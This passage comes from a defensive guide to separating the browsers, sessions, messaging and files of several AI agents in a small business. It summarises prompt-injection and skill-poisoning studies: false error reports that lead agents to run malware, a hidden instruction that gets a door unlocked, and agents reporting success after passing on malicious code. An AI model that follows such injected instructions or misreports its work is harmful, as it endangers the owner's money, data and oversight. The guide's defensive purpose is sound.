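| Profile directories under one operating-system user | Often, from the files on disk | Yes, through an open debugging port |
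| Separate operating-system users | Not from disk, if the folders are private | Only through an open debugging port |
| Separate machines | No, unless a backup or shared folder copies them | Only if the port is open to the network |

A browser context is a partition within one running browser, much like a private window. *Isolation*, a page in the documentation for the browser automation tool Playwright, says each context has its own cookies and storage. If Books signs in to the bank in one context, Inbox still gets a login page in another. This is enough to prevent accidents, such as Release finding the bank portal open and using it to buy a larger hosting plan.

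Playwright gives each test its own context so that one test's failure doesn't affect another. A test of a chat site might need an administrator and an ordinary user, and a single program controls both contexts. The test doesn't involve any attempt to get from one context to the other. Playwright also documents a command that returns every open context in a browser. The DevTools post says that any program connected through the debugging protocol can attach to pages in all of them, and that its author's team never designed contexts as a security boundary.

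Browser contexts may still keep sessions apart if an agent can't run its own code and has only a tool tied to one context. The separation then depends on that tool, and an agent with a command line can look for the browser's debugging port to bypass it.

A separate profile directory gives each agent its own browser process and its own files. Since version 136, Chrome has refused to open its default data directory for remote debugging. *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) says attackers were increasingly using the feature to extract cookies. Debugging now requires a different directory, which has its own encryption key. For agents that run under the same user, this is weaker than the operating-system-level isolation the DevTools post describes. The change protects the owner's everyday profile from a debugging session in another directory, but it doesn't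 protect Books's directory from Inbox.

Somé, Airan and colleagues (2025), in *User Profiles*, studied what browsers store on disk. Firefox stores cookies unencrypted, so Inbox could read them. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, encrypts cookie values, but the researchers got around the encryption. With permission to write to the browser's profile folder, they could also install malicious extensions and add certificates that let an attacker intercept encrypted traffic. Most of their attacks didn't affect Safari.

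Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that Chrome doesn't promise to stop such attacks because no application can defend itself against software running with the privileges of the user's operating-system account. That software can change the application's files or read its data. The FAQ recommends a separate operating-system account for each person who shares a computer, and the same advice applies to agents.

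Default settings can hide how much two agents share. Playwright's browser server names each profile after the project folder, so different projects get different profiles, but Inbox and Books would share one if they worked in the same folder. A second profile from Chrome's menu wouldn't separate them enough either, because it normally sits in the same data directory and runs in the same browser process.

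Separate operating-system users protect the files but not an open debugging port, because programs run by other users can normally connect to it too. If Books needs automation, its program should control Chrome through a private pipe, which connects the browser only to the program that started it.

The owner can also undo the separation with one click. Chrome lets an agent attach to a running browser if the user approves the connection, and OpenClaw can then list the open tabs. Approving the connection for Inbox would expose every signed-in site in that browser, not just the page the owner had in mind.

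### Setting up a session for Books

For the company's computer, the owner can set up the bank session like this:

1. Create an operating-system user for Books and put its browser profile in that user's private folder. Then try to open the folder from Inbox's account, which should fail.
2. Start the browser without an open debugging port.
3. Sign in only to the accounting system and the bank, using Books's limited bank user. Don't sign the browser itself in to the owner's Google or Microsoft account, because that may synchronize saved passwords.
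4. Have Books make the day's payments and then use the bank's sign-out button.
5. Open the bank portal again and check that it asks for a login.
6. Try the company's other services in the same profile and see whether any of them opens without a password.

Step 4 matters because closing a tab usually leaves the session active. Deleting the cookie removes only the browser's copy, and another copy may keep working until the bank ends the session. If Books needs the session for 15 minutes a day, signing out afterwards limits the open session to about 1% of the day. An attacker could still wait for those 15 minutes, so signing out works best with a private profile.

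Step 6 is to check single sign-on, which lets one login at a provider such as Google or Microsoft open several services. Suppose the owner signs Books in to the accounting system with the company's Google account. Because Google sets its own cookie, the Google session usually stays open when Books signs out of the accounting system. One click can then reopen it without a password, and the same Google session may open the company's mailbox. If that mailbox receives password-reset links, Books can use them to reach far more than the map shows.

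A separate password for the accounting system solves this, as does a Google account for Books that can access only the accounting system. To end an existing session, the owner has to sign out of both the accounting system and Google.

On Grok Bot, a private session for Books requires a separate user account.

### The price in logins and blocked automation

If Books works 20 days a month and signs in to both the bank and the accounting system each day, it needs 40 logins a month. Staying signed in to the accounting system and signing out only of the bank cuts that to 20. This is a reasonable compromise because a false entry in the accounts is easier to correct than a payment is to recover.

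Some logins also need a person. Grok Bot hands control to the user for single sign-on, passkeys, approvals on another device and any CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) that the Bot can't pass. If a site asks for verification again, xAI recommends that the Bot pause and notify the user instead of working around the check. A bank that requires approval on the owner's phone would interrupt them 20 times a month. These interruptions have some value, since the owner would notice a login at an unexpected time.

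Trail of Bits advises makers of agentic browsers to run the agent's tools in a separate browser instance with none of the user's cookies, but it also acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience that attracts people to such browsers. Asking the user to sign in again restores some access but adds friction. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* instead promotes connecting the agent to the user's own browser, because a sandboxed session lacks some of that browser's tools and state.

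Books may not be able to use the bank portal at all. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Claude for Chrome blocks banking sites, and some banks block automated browsers. Books could then use the bank's API, if there is one, or prepare a payment file for the owner to upload.

Automation can also lead the owner to use a less secure browser. Harris recommends Chrome for Testing for automated work, but Chromium's FAQ warns that this version doesn't update itself and is unsafe on any untrusted website. The research agent regularly visits such sites, so it should use ordinary Chrome with its own data directory and automatic updates.

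## Limiting messages and access to conversation histories

Even if Books has its own accounts and browser, it may still pay a bill because Inbox asks it to. Inbox may also find a password in one of Books's old conversations. The separations made so far prevent neither, because Books makes the payment with its own access, and the password was already outside the place where the owner protected it.

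### How a request borrows another agent's access

In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user installs a third-party web-search agent. The agent has no access to the user's smart lock, but it has hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be opened before each search. The framework, AIOS-AutoGen, sends every message to all the agents, so the agent that controls the lock receives the request and opens the door. The lock accepts the command because that agent is allowed to give it.

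The attack also worked when a benign search agent passed on the same request after reading it in text it had retrieved. Ji and colleagues also carried out the attack on two other frameworks, one of which sends messages to a single recipient instead of to everyone. These were demonstrations, so they have no success rates.

The default grouping caused much of the harm in the first version. Whoever installed the search agent wanted web searches and never decided to connect the agent to the lock. When every agent can message every other, each new agent adds another way to reach everything that the agents already on the computer can access.

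### Experiments on instructions passed between agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often a hostile page or file could make a group of agents run an attacker's program. It tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly in their default setups. In most of these, an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns the work) decides which agent acts next.

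The attack imitates an error report. An agent opens the hostile file and finds a notice that the file can't be read normally and has to be run. The agent reports this to the orchestrator. The instruction now looks like another agent's account of a technical problem, and the orchestrator asks a different agent to run the file.

The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On CrewAI, they used only the OpenAI models because the others didn't work. They ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. The table gives the average share of runs in which the harmful program was executed, next to the results of two comparison tests.

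| Setup | False error report on a web page | Ordinary prompt injection | Direct request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages are approximate. For AutoGen's Round Robin setup, the four models' separate rates average about 77%, not 58%. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 100%. Success also depended on the attack's route. On MetaGPT, the same kind of attack worked only 3% of the time when it came from a local file.

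The contrast is clearest for GPT-4o, which refused 72% of direct requests to run the harmful program and never carried one out. With the false error report, it ran the program in 58% to 90% of tests, depending on the setup. A model's refusals in a chat window are therefore poor evidence of what it will do for another agent.

An agent's refusal or warning also sometimes failed to stop other agents from running harmful code. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but it told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded, and the orchestrator then had the code run.

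Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025. They gave agents access to a command line and tried to get them to install malware by three routes. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Source of the instruction | Models that installed the malware |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 17 of 18 |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
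| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

These figures are shares of models, so they don't show how often any one model would fail. The finding about trust between agents also rests on few cases. One model resisted the user's prompt and three resisted the document, so at most four models changed their behaviour when the request came from another agent. The second agent in this design also got all its work from the first and never dealt with a person. It couldn't refuse the first agent without refusing all work, so the result may not apply to agents that also take requests from people.

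Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Pirch and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted many attacks that worked on a weaker model, so current models may well do better in these experiments too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) presents a newer benchmark of how much authority agents give to the output of the agents they call. An owner can still use the older studies to see which routes attacks take, but their percentages are not a reliable basis for planning.

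### What a conversation history gives away

An agent's conversation history often reveals more than the files it works with. Books's history might contain a supplier's bank details, Dana's questions about unpaid invoices and an access key from an error message. It also records how the owner phrases requests and approvals, which would help a hijacked Inbox fake them convincingly.

OpenClaw calls each conversation a session, which is different from a website login session. OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes tools that let an agent list sessions, read them and search their text. The search tool makes theft easy because a hijacked Inbox can search for "password" in every history open to it without knowing which ones might contain a password.

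The reading tool returns credentials unmasked. It leaves out tool call results unless the agent asks for them, cuts long passages at 4,000 characters and returns at most 80 kilobytes of messages at a time. These limits keep the output manageable, but they protect few secrets, because an access key is much shorter than 4,000 characters.

### OpenClaw's visibility settings

One setting determines which sessions the tools can reach. OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists four values.

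| Value | What an agent can reach |
|---|---|
| *self* | Only the current session |
| *tree* | The current session and those it started. From the agent's main session, all of that agent's sessions |
| *agent* | All of the same agent's sessions, including those with other users |
| *all* (default) | Every session on the gateway, including other agents' and other users' |

OpenClaw's default used to be the narrower *tree*, according to documentation from early 2026. An owner who set up several agents at that time should check which value applies now.

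By default, a sandboxed agent can reach only the sessions it has started, whatever the general setting. But according to OpenClaw, agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's history. To keep Inbox from reading Books's history, the owner therefore has to restrict Inbox rather than sandbox Books.

Another setting gives each person who writes to an agent a separate conversation. This keeps one customer's messages out of another's context, but it doesn't restrict the session tools, which by default still let the agent open both conversations.

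The gateway uses a session key to identify which conversation a request is about, but the key doesn't authorize access. OpenClaw calls it "a routing selector, not an authorization token" and rejects bug reports that assume otherwise. The gateway decides on access from the visibility setting and its rules on which agents may interact. Making keys long or secret would add no protection under the default setting, because any agent outside a sandbox can list them.

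Like folder permissions, these settings restrict only OpenClaw's own tools. Histories are stored in a database on the host, so an agent with command-line access could presumably read them directly, or edit the configuration file. OpenClaw's maintainers treat anyone who can change that file as a trusted operator. The settings therefore help against mistakes and hijacked agents that have only a few tools, but they don't replace separate gateways.

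### Choosing which pairs may talk

By default, OpenClaw also lets any agent outside a sandbox message any other agent on the same gateway. The owner can restrict this with a general list called *allow*, which must include both the sender and the recipient.

The list names individual agents, not pairs of sender and recipient. If the owner needs messages from Inbox to Books and from Research to Release, all four agents must be on the list, which then permits messages in all 12 directions among them.

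An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration* warns that an empty *allow* list counts as no list, so every agent can reach every other. Deleting an agent also removes its name from the list. An owner who tries to reduce access by deleting the last agents on the list therefore lets all the remaining agents talk to each other.

A newer setting, *send*, belongs to a single agent and names the agents it may write to. An empty *send* list blocks that agent's messages to other agents and stays that way after deletions. Suppose the owner keeps all four agents on one gateway and wants only Inbox to write to Books:

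| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | *agent* | No agent can read another's history |
| *allow* | Inbox, Books | Research and Release can't message other agents or receive their messages |
| Inbox's *send* | Books | Inbox can start an exchange with Books |
| Books's *send* | Empty | Books can answer Inbox but can't write to it first |

Setting *send* alone wouldn't be enough, because it changes only write permission. Under the default visibility, Inbox could still read Books's history.

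The owner can also choose Always, Ask or Never for the messages a session sends and for those it receives. The default is Always. With Ask, a person has to approve a message before the receiving agent starts work on it. Agents can't change this preference with their session tools.

These limits don't make Books safe from the one agent that may write to it. OpenClaw warns that the recipient "can still disclose data or act on the request", so if Inbox asks for the bank balance, Books may answer. The gateway marks each such message as coming from another session, not a user. The model can use this information, but it still decides what to do with it.

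### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in agent teams, where one session leads and starts others, called teammates, that work in parallel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental and off by default. Once it is on, a team can form without the user asking for one, because a helper that the lead names usually becomes a teammate.

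Each teammate starts in the lead's permission mode, which determines what it may do without asking. If the lead skips permission checks, so does every teammate. The exception is a mode that allows only tools approved beforehand, which teammates don't inherit. A user can change a teammate's mode once the teammate is running but can't choose a different one at the start.

The owner can define a role with its own list of tools, and Claude Code then restricts a teammate with that role to those tools plus the ones for messages and shared tasks. In the default display mode, however, a teammate ignores the role's connector list and loads the connectors from the user's and project's settings. Two roles that list different connectors can therefore load the same ones.

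Claude Code lets any teammate message any other, but by default it gives them less access to conversation histories than OpenClaw does. A new teammate gets a written task from the lead and the general project instructions, but not the lead's conversation, so the lead has to include any fact the teammate needs from it.

Claude Code also limits what a message can do. It tells the recipient that the text comes from another Claude session, and a teammate can't approve a permission prompt for the user. Prompts from all teammates appear in the lead's session, where a person answers them. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most prompts, the classifier also reviews each message before delivery and disregards claims that the user has approved something.

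Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes similar rules for messages between sessions that a user starts separately. This messaging is on by default where a session meets the requirements. The protections differ in strength. If a message asks for an action that the receiving session may not take by itself, Claude Code prompts the user, regardless of how the model judges the request. The model is also instructed not to ask another session to do something the user has denied, and not to change settings at another session's request, but a hijacked model might ignore these instructions.

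A prompt also appears only when the receiving session lacks permission for the action. If the owner has already allowed that session to publish the website without asking, a message from another session can lead it to publish with no prompt. Owners may grant such permissions to save time, but anyone who can persuade the session to act can then use them.

Users can set a session to accept messages from other sessions, hold them for approval, or refuse them. The file system can separate sessions more strongly. Sessions on one machine find each other through files, so a session in a container and one on the host can't exchange messages this way. Running sessions as separate operating-system users with private home folders would probably have the same effect. Teammates running as the same user don't get this protection, because their mailboxes are ordinary files in that user's home folder and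 any other program running as that user could presumably write to them.

### SEAGENT: checking the path behind an action

The products described so far check who may send a message. SEAGENT, a research system by Ji and colleagues, instead checks what led up to an action. It uses mandatory access control, which means that a central set of rules applies to every agent and no agent can waive them. It works like this:

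1. Someone labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels say whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. Agents and databases also carry a label for trustworthiness.
2. When a user makes a request, SEAGENT starts a graph with the user and the first agent.
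3. It adds an arrow each time information moves, for example from a tool to an agent or from one agent to another.
4. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT compares the path leading to it with the rules, starting with the most specific.
5. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. If none matches, the action goes ahead.
6. After the request, SEAGENT clears the graph and the agents' working context. If a later request needs earlier information, a memory component brings it back together with a record of where it came from.

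In the smart-lock example, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlock tool. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears anywhere on the path. The search agent is unverified, so the rule blocks the unlock tool without a language model having to judge whether the message is suspicious.

The company's case is harder. Inbox isn't third-party software, so it would probably count as trusted, and that rule wouldn't apply to it. A second rule would apply, because it blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside text, such as emails. But every invoice also arrives by email, so the rule would stop Books from paying any of them. The owner would have to change the rule to ask for approval instead of blocking, and a person would again have to approve payments.

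The rule could also miss content that one agent passes to another in a file. If Inbox saves an invoice and Books opens it during a later request, the new graph shows only a local file. To prevent this, the owner would need to label the tool that reads the invoice folder as a source of outside text.

#### Protection and cost

Ji and colleagues compared SEAGENT with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

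| Test | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, injected instructions | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, injected instructions | 7% to 46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents | 50% to 80% | 3% to 55% | 0% |

The zeros don't cover attacks through messages between agents. No large benchmark existed for these attacks, so the researchers tested SEAGENT only on the smart-lock case. The results also depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected its mistakes. An owner who adds a tool would have to repeat this work.

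In a test with 52 tools, SEAGENT blocked two harmless tasks in which an agent looked something up in Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, as Ji and colleagues suggest, would prevent these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let text from strangers lead to sensitive actions.

The rule checks take a few thousandths of a second. Most of the overhead comes from the memory component. In short conversations, it increased token use by about a third and made tasks take between 1.6 and 3.2 times as long. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% on average, and from 74% to 50% in tasks that needed two tools.

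SEAGENT's memory design can save money. In longer tasks with five or nine agents, SEAGENT used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than a system that kept every conversation in full, though users had to send slightly more messages. Rule enforcement was off in that test, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt a group of agents.

### Rules for requests between agents

The company's agents have so far needed only the invoice folder. Suppose suppliers now often write to ask whether an invoice has been paid. Inbox can't see the accounts, so it has to ask Books, and the owner has to open a second path between them.

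The owner should first let Inbox write to Books and Books answer, and allow no other messages between agents. If the two run under separate gateways or operating-system users, as the company's plan requires, a small program that accepts requests only from Inbox's user can connect them.

That program should accept a form and not free text:

| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Request | Payment status |
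| Invoice number | Up to ten digits |
| Supplier | An email address |

The program should reject everything else, including a request to pay. It can also limit Inbox to, for example, 30 questions a day, so that a hijacked agent can try fewer invoice numbers. If the program looks up the status itself, Books's language model never sees the supplier's words and can't follow an instruction in them.

Answers and error reports also need a fixed form. Triedman and colleagues tested an attack carried in an error message, which designers may not think of as a request. "Paid", "scheduled", "not found" and "ask the owner" would be enough here. Free text in the error field would let an attacker's instructions travel back to the agent that made the request.

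A form limits the kind of action an agent can request, but the values in it can still be wrong. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defence that uses the user's request to fix the order of an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked for his daughter to be given door access and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL planned the correct two steps, but an attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, so the attacker got the access. Similarly, a valid payment form could contain a criminal's account number.

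#### Whose request is it?

When Books works for Dana, it may do only what Dana may do. Handling the payment question is likewise limited to what the supplier may do, so the program should check that the invoice belongs to that supplier, even though the request comes from Inbox.

OpenClaw does something similar for people. When one session hands work to another, it passes on the original requester's identity and checks that person's current access again before the work takes effect. A guest's request still has only a guest's access, even if it continues in the owner's session. In some cases an agent can name another participant as the requester, but OpenClaw records this separately from whether that participant asked for or approved the action.

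The method works only if there is a person to identify. Scheduled jobs follow the ordinary session rules instead. If Inbox checks the mail every few minutes, the supplier who wrote the email probably never appears as a requester, so the owner has to build the check into the form, as in the example.

A check on the requester also fails if someone else can impersonate them. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes such a flaw in the business software platform ServiceNow, which Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found in October 2025. To link an account, ServiceNow's chat agent accepted an email address together with a secret that was the same everywhere. An attacker who knew someone's address could therefore impersonate them without a password or second factor. The AI agents correctly checked the impersonated person's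 rights instead of the attacker's, so the attacker could have them act with all of that person's rights.

Sender addresses on emails are easy to forge too. The company can avoid relying on them by sending the answer only to the address it already has on file for the supplier. A forger would then learn nothing, though the real supplier would receive a puzzling email.

#### Who will read the answer?

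An answer can reach people other than the one who asked. Kolhe proposes applying the limit for shared Slack connections to each answer, so that the agent fetches only what every reader is allowed to see. Kolhe works on products for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for this kind of check, but the approach doesn't depend on a product. Limiting what the agent fetches is safer than removing secrets from a finished answer, because the agent never receives them.

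Suppose a supplier asks about an invoice and copies in a customer. The supplier is allowed to know the payment date but the customer is not, so Inbox should reply only to the supplier.

A message from one agent to another should be treated as readable by everyone the receiving agent talks to. Inbox writes to strangers all day, so the owner should let Books tell it only what a stranger could safely learn, even though Books may treat a reply to Inbox as internal. This rule allows Books to share a payment date for the right supplier but not the bank balance.

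OpenAI keeps its workspace agents' memory separate for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and doesn't combine ChatGPT memory with Slack memory. Something one person tells the agent in a Slack channel may still come up later when another member asks, even if that member joined afterwards. Before adding a person or an agent to a shared conversation, the owner should check what its history contains. If it contains a key, the owner should replace the key as well as remove the message, because another agent may have copied the key.

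## Reviewing files before another agent uses them

The payment-status form keeps free text out of Inbox's questions, but every invoice Books receives is still a file that a stranger wrote. The owner therefore needs a check between the two agents. What to check depends on how a file could do harm.

| Risk | Example | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The file reveals a secret | Release saves an error log containing its repository key where Research can read it | Before the file leaves the sender's private folder |
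| The file carries instructions to its reader | A line in an invoice asks Books to update the supplier's bank details | Before an agent with more access reads it |
| The file runs or changes a setting | A spreadsheet contains a macro, or a new file replaces the browser's configuration | Before any program opens or installs it |

A check for one risk does little about the others. A scan for secrets looks for text that matches known key formats, so it would probably find the repository key but miss a password in an ordinary sentence. A virus scan looks for harmful code, which a text-only invoice doesn't contain. In Grok Bot's email feature, xAI removes the body and attachments from mail that fails a spam or virus scan and doesn't let that mail start a routine, but a polite email about new bank details would probably pass both scans.

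### Files that agents load by themselves

A file such as an invoice usually affects only the task that reads it. Skills, startup scripts, project instructions and saved memory are more dangerous because later tasks load them automatically, when people may have forgotten where they came from.

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of work, often with scripts. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain in *Skill-Inject* (2026) that an agent starts with only each skill's name, location and short description, and decides for itself when to open the rest. Most skills come from other people, and users rarely read them closely.

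The researchers planted harmful instructions in 23 skills and gave coding agents ordinary tasks that used them, for 202 combinations. Up to 80% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For most models, more than half of the most blatant instructions worked at least once in five varied attempts.

The same model can be much safer with web pages than with skills. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes a model that resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a browser but failed when similar harm came from a skill file. The researchers wrote those skills themselves and do not claim that published skills are malicious. However, Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills.

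Schmotz and colleagues point out that many defences look for instructions where there should only be data. This check doesn't work for skills, which consist of instructions, so the reviewer has to decide whether each instruction is harmful.

Saved memory poses a different problem because the agent has to be able to write to it. Agents like OpenClaw keep lasting notes in text files and summarize old conversations when they run out of room. Pirch and colleagues warn that a planted sentence or a tool's mistake can persist in these notes and summaries and influence later work. If Inbox and Books shared a memory, one false note that the owner no longer wants to approve new suppliers could mislead Books for months. Jing and colleagues cite a 2026 attack, Trojan Hippo, that used poisoned memory to extract data later. They add that undoing such damage is much harder with several agents than with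 one.

### Who may write to which folder

The earlier plan had one invoice folder, which Inbox could write to and Books could read. With a checking program between the agents, there are two handover folders. As before, the sender can write to each folder and the receiver can only read it.

| Folder | Who can write | Who else can read |
|---|---|---|
| Private working folder, one for each role | The agent in that role | Nobody |
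| Incoming invoices | Inbox | The checking program |
| Checked invoices | The checking program | Books |
| Shared library | The owner | All four agents |

The checking program runs under its own operating-system user and has no bank login. Books can't write to either handover folder, so it can't leave text there for Inbox, and it keeps its list of paid invoices in its private folder.

The library holds skills, project instructions and any scripts that the agents share. Each agent's own startup and settings files should also be read-only to that agent, or a hijacked Books could change how it starts the next morning. Memory stays in the private folders. An agent that writes a useful new skill can save a draft in its private folder, and the owner can read it and copy it into the library.

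Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace* describes a similar library for companies, with a central, versioned store of skills and reference documents that no workspace can change. But Cloudflare also lets a team override the central skills with local ones. An attacker who can write a local skill could therefore override a central one without changing the library, so the owner should check which copy an agent uses when two have the same name.

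This layout won't work for Bots on one Grok Bot account, because each Bot can open every file. If one Bot adds a tool server that starts from a command, the others can use that too.

### A changed file needs a new review

A reviewer approves the exact contents of a file at the time of review. If someone edits the file afterwards, nobody has reviewed the new version, even though the file's name and approval look the same.

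A hash makes the change visible. It is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing one character gives a different value. If H is the hash function, an agent may use file f only if

H(f now) = H(f when reviewed).

The order of work matters:

1. Copy the file to a place where its sender can't change it.
2. Review that copy and compute its hash.
3. Save the hash in a list that no agent can edit.
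4. Before each use, compute the hash again and refuse the file if it doesn't match.

For an invoice, the first step provides most of the protection, because only the checking program can write to the second folder and Books usually reads the file the same day. The hash matters more for skills, which stay in use for months and receive updates. A version number can replace the hash only if nobody can overwrite an existing version.

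*SkillHarm* (2026) tests this kind of change. In some of its trials, the skill folder changes while an agent completes a task with a poisoned skill. A second task then uses the altered folder, and the harm is meant to appear there. A review before the first task would miss the change. A read-only library would prevent it, and checking the folder's hash before the second task would reveal it.

A hash covers only what is in the folder. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that examines a fixed copy of a skill. The scanner can report a link to an outside page, but it doesn't treat that page as fixed. If a skill depends on an outside page, the owner should save a copy with the skill and review both, or reject the skill.

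### How often reviewers are wrong

Most published error rates for file review concern skills. Mecca and colleagues summarize MalSkillBench, a June 2026 benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Scanners with fixed rules caught only 21% to 35% of the attacks that used planted instructions or took control of the agent. Detectors that use a language model caught up to 98%.

SkillSecurer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, found all 345 planted attacks in its tests. That is a strong result, but a scanner that misses one attack in 200 would still get a perfect score about 18% of the time. Real attackers may also use attacks that the test set doesn't contain.

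Reviews can also raise false alarms. In another study that Mecca and colleagues cite, researchers collected 98,380 skills, and their tool flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers confirmed 157 of these as malicious, fewer than 4%. Some of the rest may have been harmful too, but someone still had to look at thousands of skills to find those 157.

This happens whenever attacks are rare. Let p be the share of files that are hostile, r the share of hostile files that a reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

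pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one of the company's 200 monthly invoices is hostile, and a model catches 98% of hostile invoices but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will raise about 11 alarms a month, and about ten will be false. An owner who is used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

Guards that watch an agent while it works make similar errors. *CT0* (2026) tested several with two fixed injection attacks.

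| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Harmless tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First model | 4 | 13 |
| Second model | 2 | 22 |

The second model was better on both counts, so blocking attacks doesn't always prevent the agent from completing its work. A guard using a fixed text pattern stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. An owner who compares products only by the share of attacks blocked would choose the pattern without seeing how much work is lost.

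Error rates for human reviewers are harder to find. Even a careful reviewer can lack the facts needed to judge a file. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of a presentation skill with an instruction to copy every edited file to a central server. The agent should follow the instruction if the company has approved that server for backups, but otherwise the instruction is a way to steal documents. The reviewer can't tell which it is from the wording alone, and needs a list of the company's own servers and accounts.

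Installing fewer skills also leaves less to review. SkillSecurer flagged 17.6% of 954 popular public skills, mostly for weaknesses such as excessive permissions rather than planted attacks. Books may not need any skills written by strangers.

### Taking an invoice from Inbox to Books

Invoices are easier to check than skills because the company already knows most of what a genuine one should contain. Suppose the company receives invoice 4471 for €1,840, apparently from Harlow Paper. The bank account on it ends in 2207, but the company's records list Harlow's account as ending in 9315. The invoice has a note under the total that Harlow has changed banks, with a request to update the records before paying.

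1. The checking program accepts PDF files and nothing else. It turns the pages into plain images and keeps the original away from Books.
2. A language model with no tools reads the images and returns six named fields: supplier, invoice number, amount, currency, due date and bank account.
3. An ordinary program checks that each field has the right form and discards everything else. The note about the records has no field, so Books never sees it.
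4. The program looks up the supplier, the order and past payments. Harlow is a known supplier, there is an order for €1,840, and nobody has paid invoice 4471 before. The bank account doesn't match.
5. The program holds the payment and shows the owner both account numbers. The owner phones Harlow on the number already in the company's records, not the one on the invoice.

Each step leaves something for the next one to catch.

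| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one format | Programs, macros and archives | Harmful text in an ordinary PDF |
| Extract named fields | Instructions addressed to Books | Wrong values, including ones that hidden text got the model to return |
| Reject other text | A sentence where a number belongs | A correctly written account number that belongs to a criminal |
| Compare with records | Unknown suppliers, changed accounts, duplicates and unexpected amounts | False charges within the usual range, and mistakes in the records |
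| Ask a person | Bank changes that the supplier didn't make | A hurried approval, or an accomplice at the supplier |

The model in the second step reads the stranger's text, so an attacker may be able to fool it. But it can't pay anyone, and the worst it can do is fill in a field incorrectly. If it reads €1,840 as €18,400, by accident or because of an attack, checking the amount against the order will reveal the mistake. Electricity and other bills without an order need a looser test, such as a comparison with the last 12 bills, and a small overcharge will pass it.

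The comparison is reliable only if the stored records are correct. If Inbox could edit the supplier list, an attacker could change the stored account through it before sending the invoice. Books shouldn't be able to edit the bank details either. The owner should make those changes from an account that no agent can use. The bank's own list of approved payees provides a second barrier.

### Labels that follow the text

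The invoice check works because an invoice has a few predictable fields. Emails, web pages and reports lack them, so a reviewer has to judge the wording. Information-flow control avoids that judgment by labeling each piece of data with where it came from or who may read it. A program checks the labels before an agent acts.

Each email that a Grok Bot reads has a simple source label showing whether the user or someone else wrote it. The Bot is supposed to treat other people's mail as information, not instructions. As with OpenClaw's marks on messages between agents, the model still decides what to do, whereas in information-flow control ordinary code decides.

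#### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. The permitted readers are those who may read both:

R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose the owner and Books may see the bank balance, and the owner, Books and Inbox may see the delivery schedule. Then only the owner and Books may read a report that uses both.

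FIDES applies two main rules. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if trusted data led to it. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under the first rule, reading one email could stop an agent from doing anything important for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the agent's main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and return an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so it can't contain an instruction. A ten-digit invoice number carries about 33 bits, which is too little for much of an instruction but enough to identify the wrong invoice.

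#### CaMeL

CaMeL, the defence from the door-access example, fixes the plan in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and it works like this:

1. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed.
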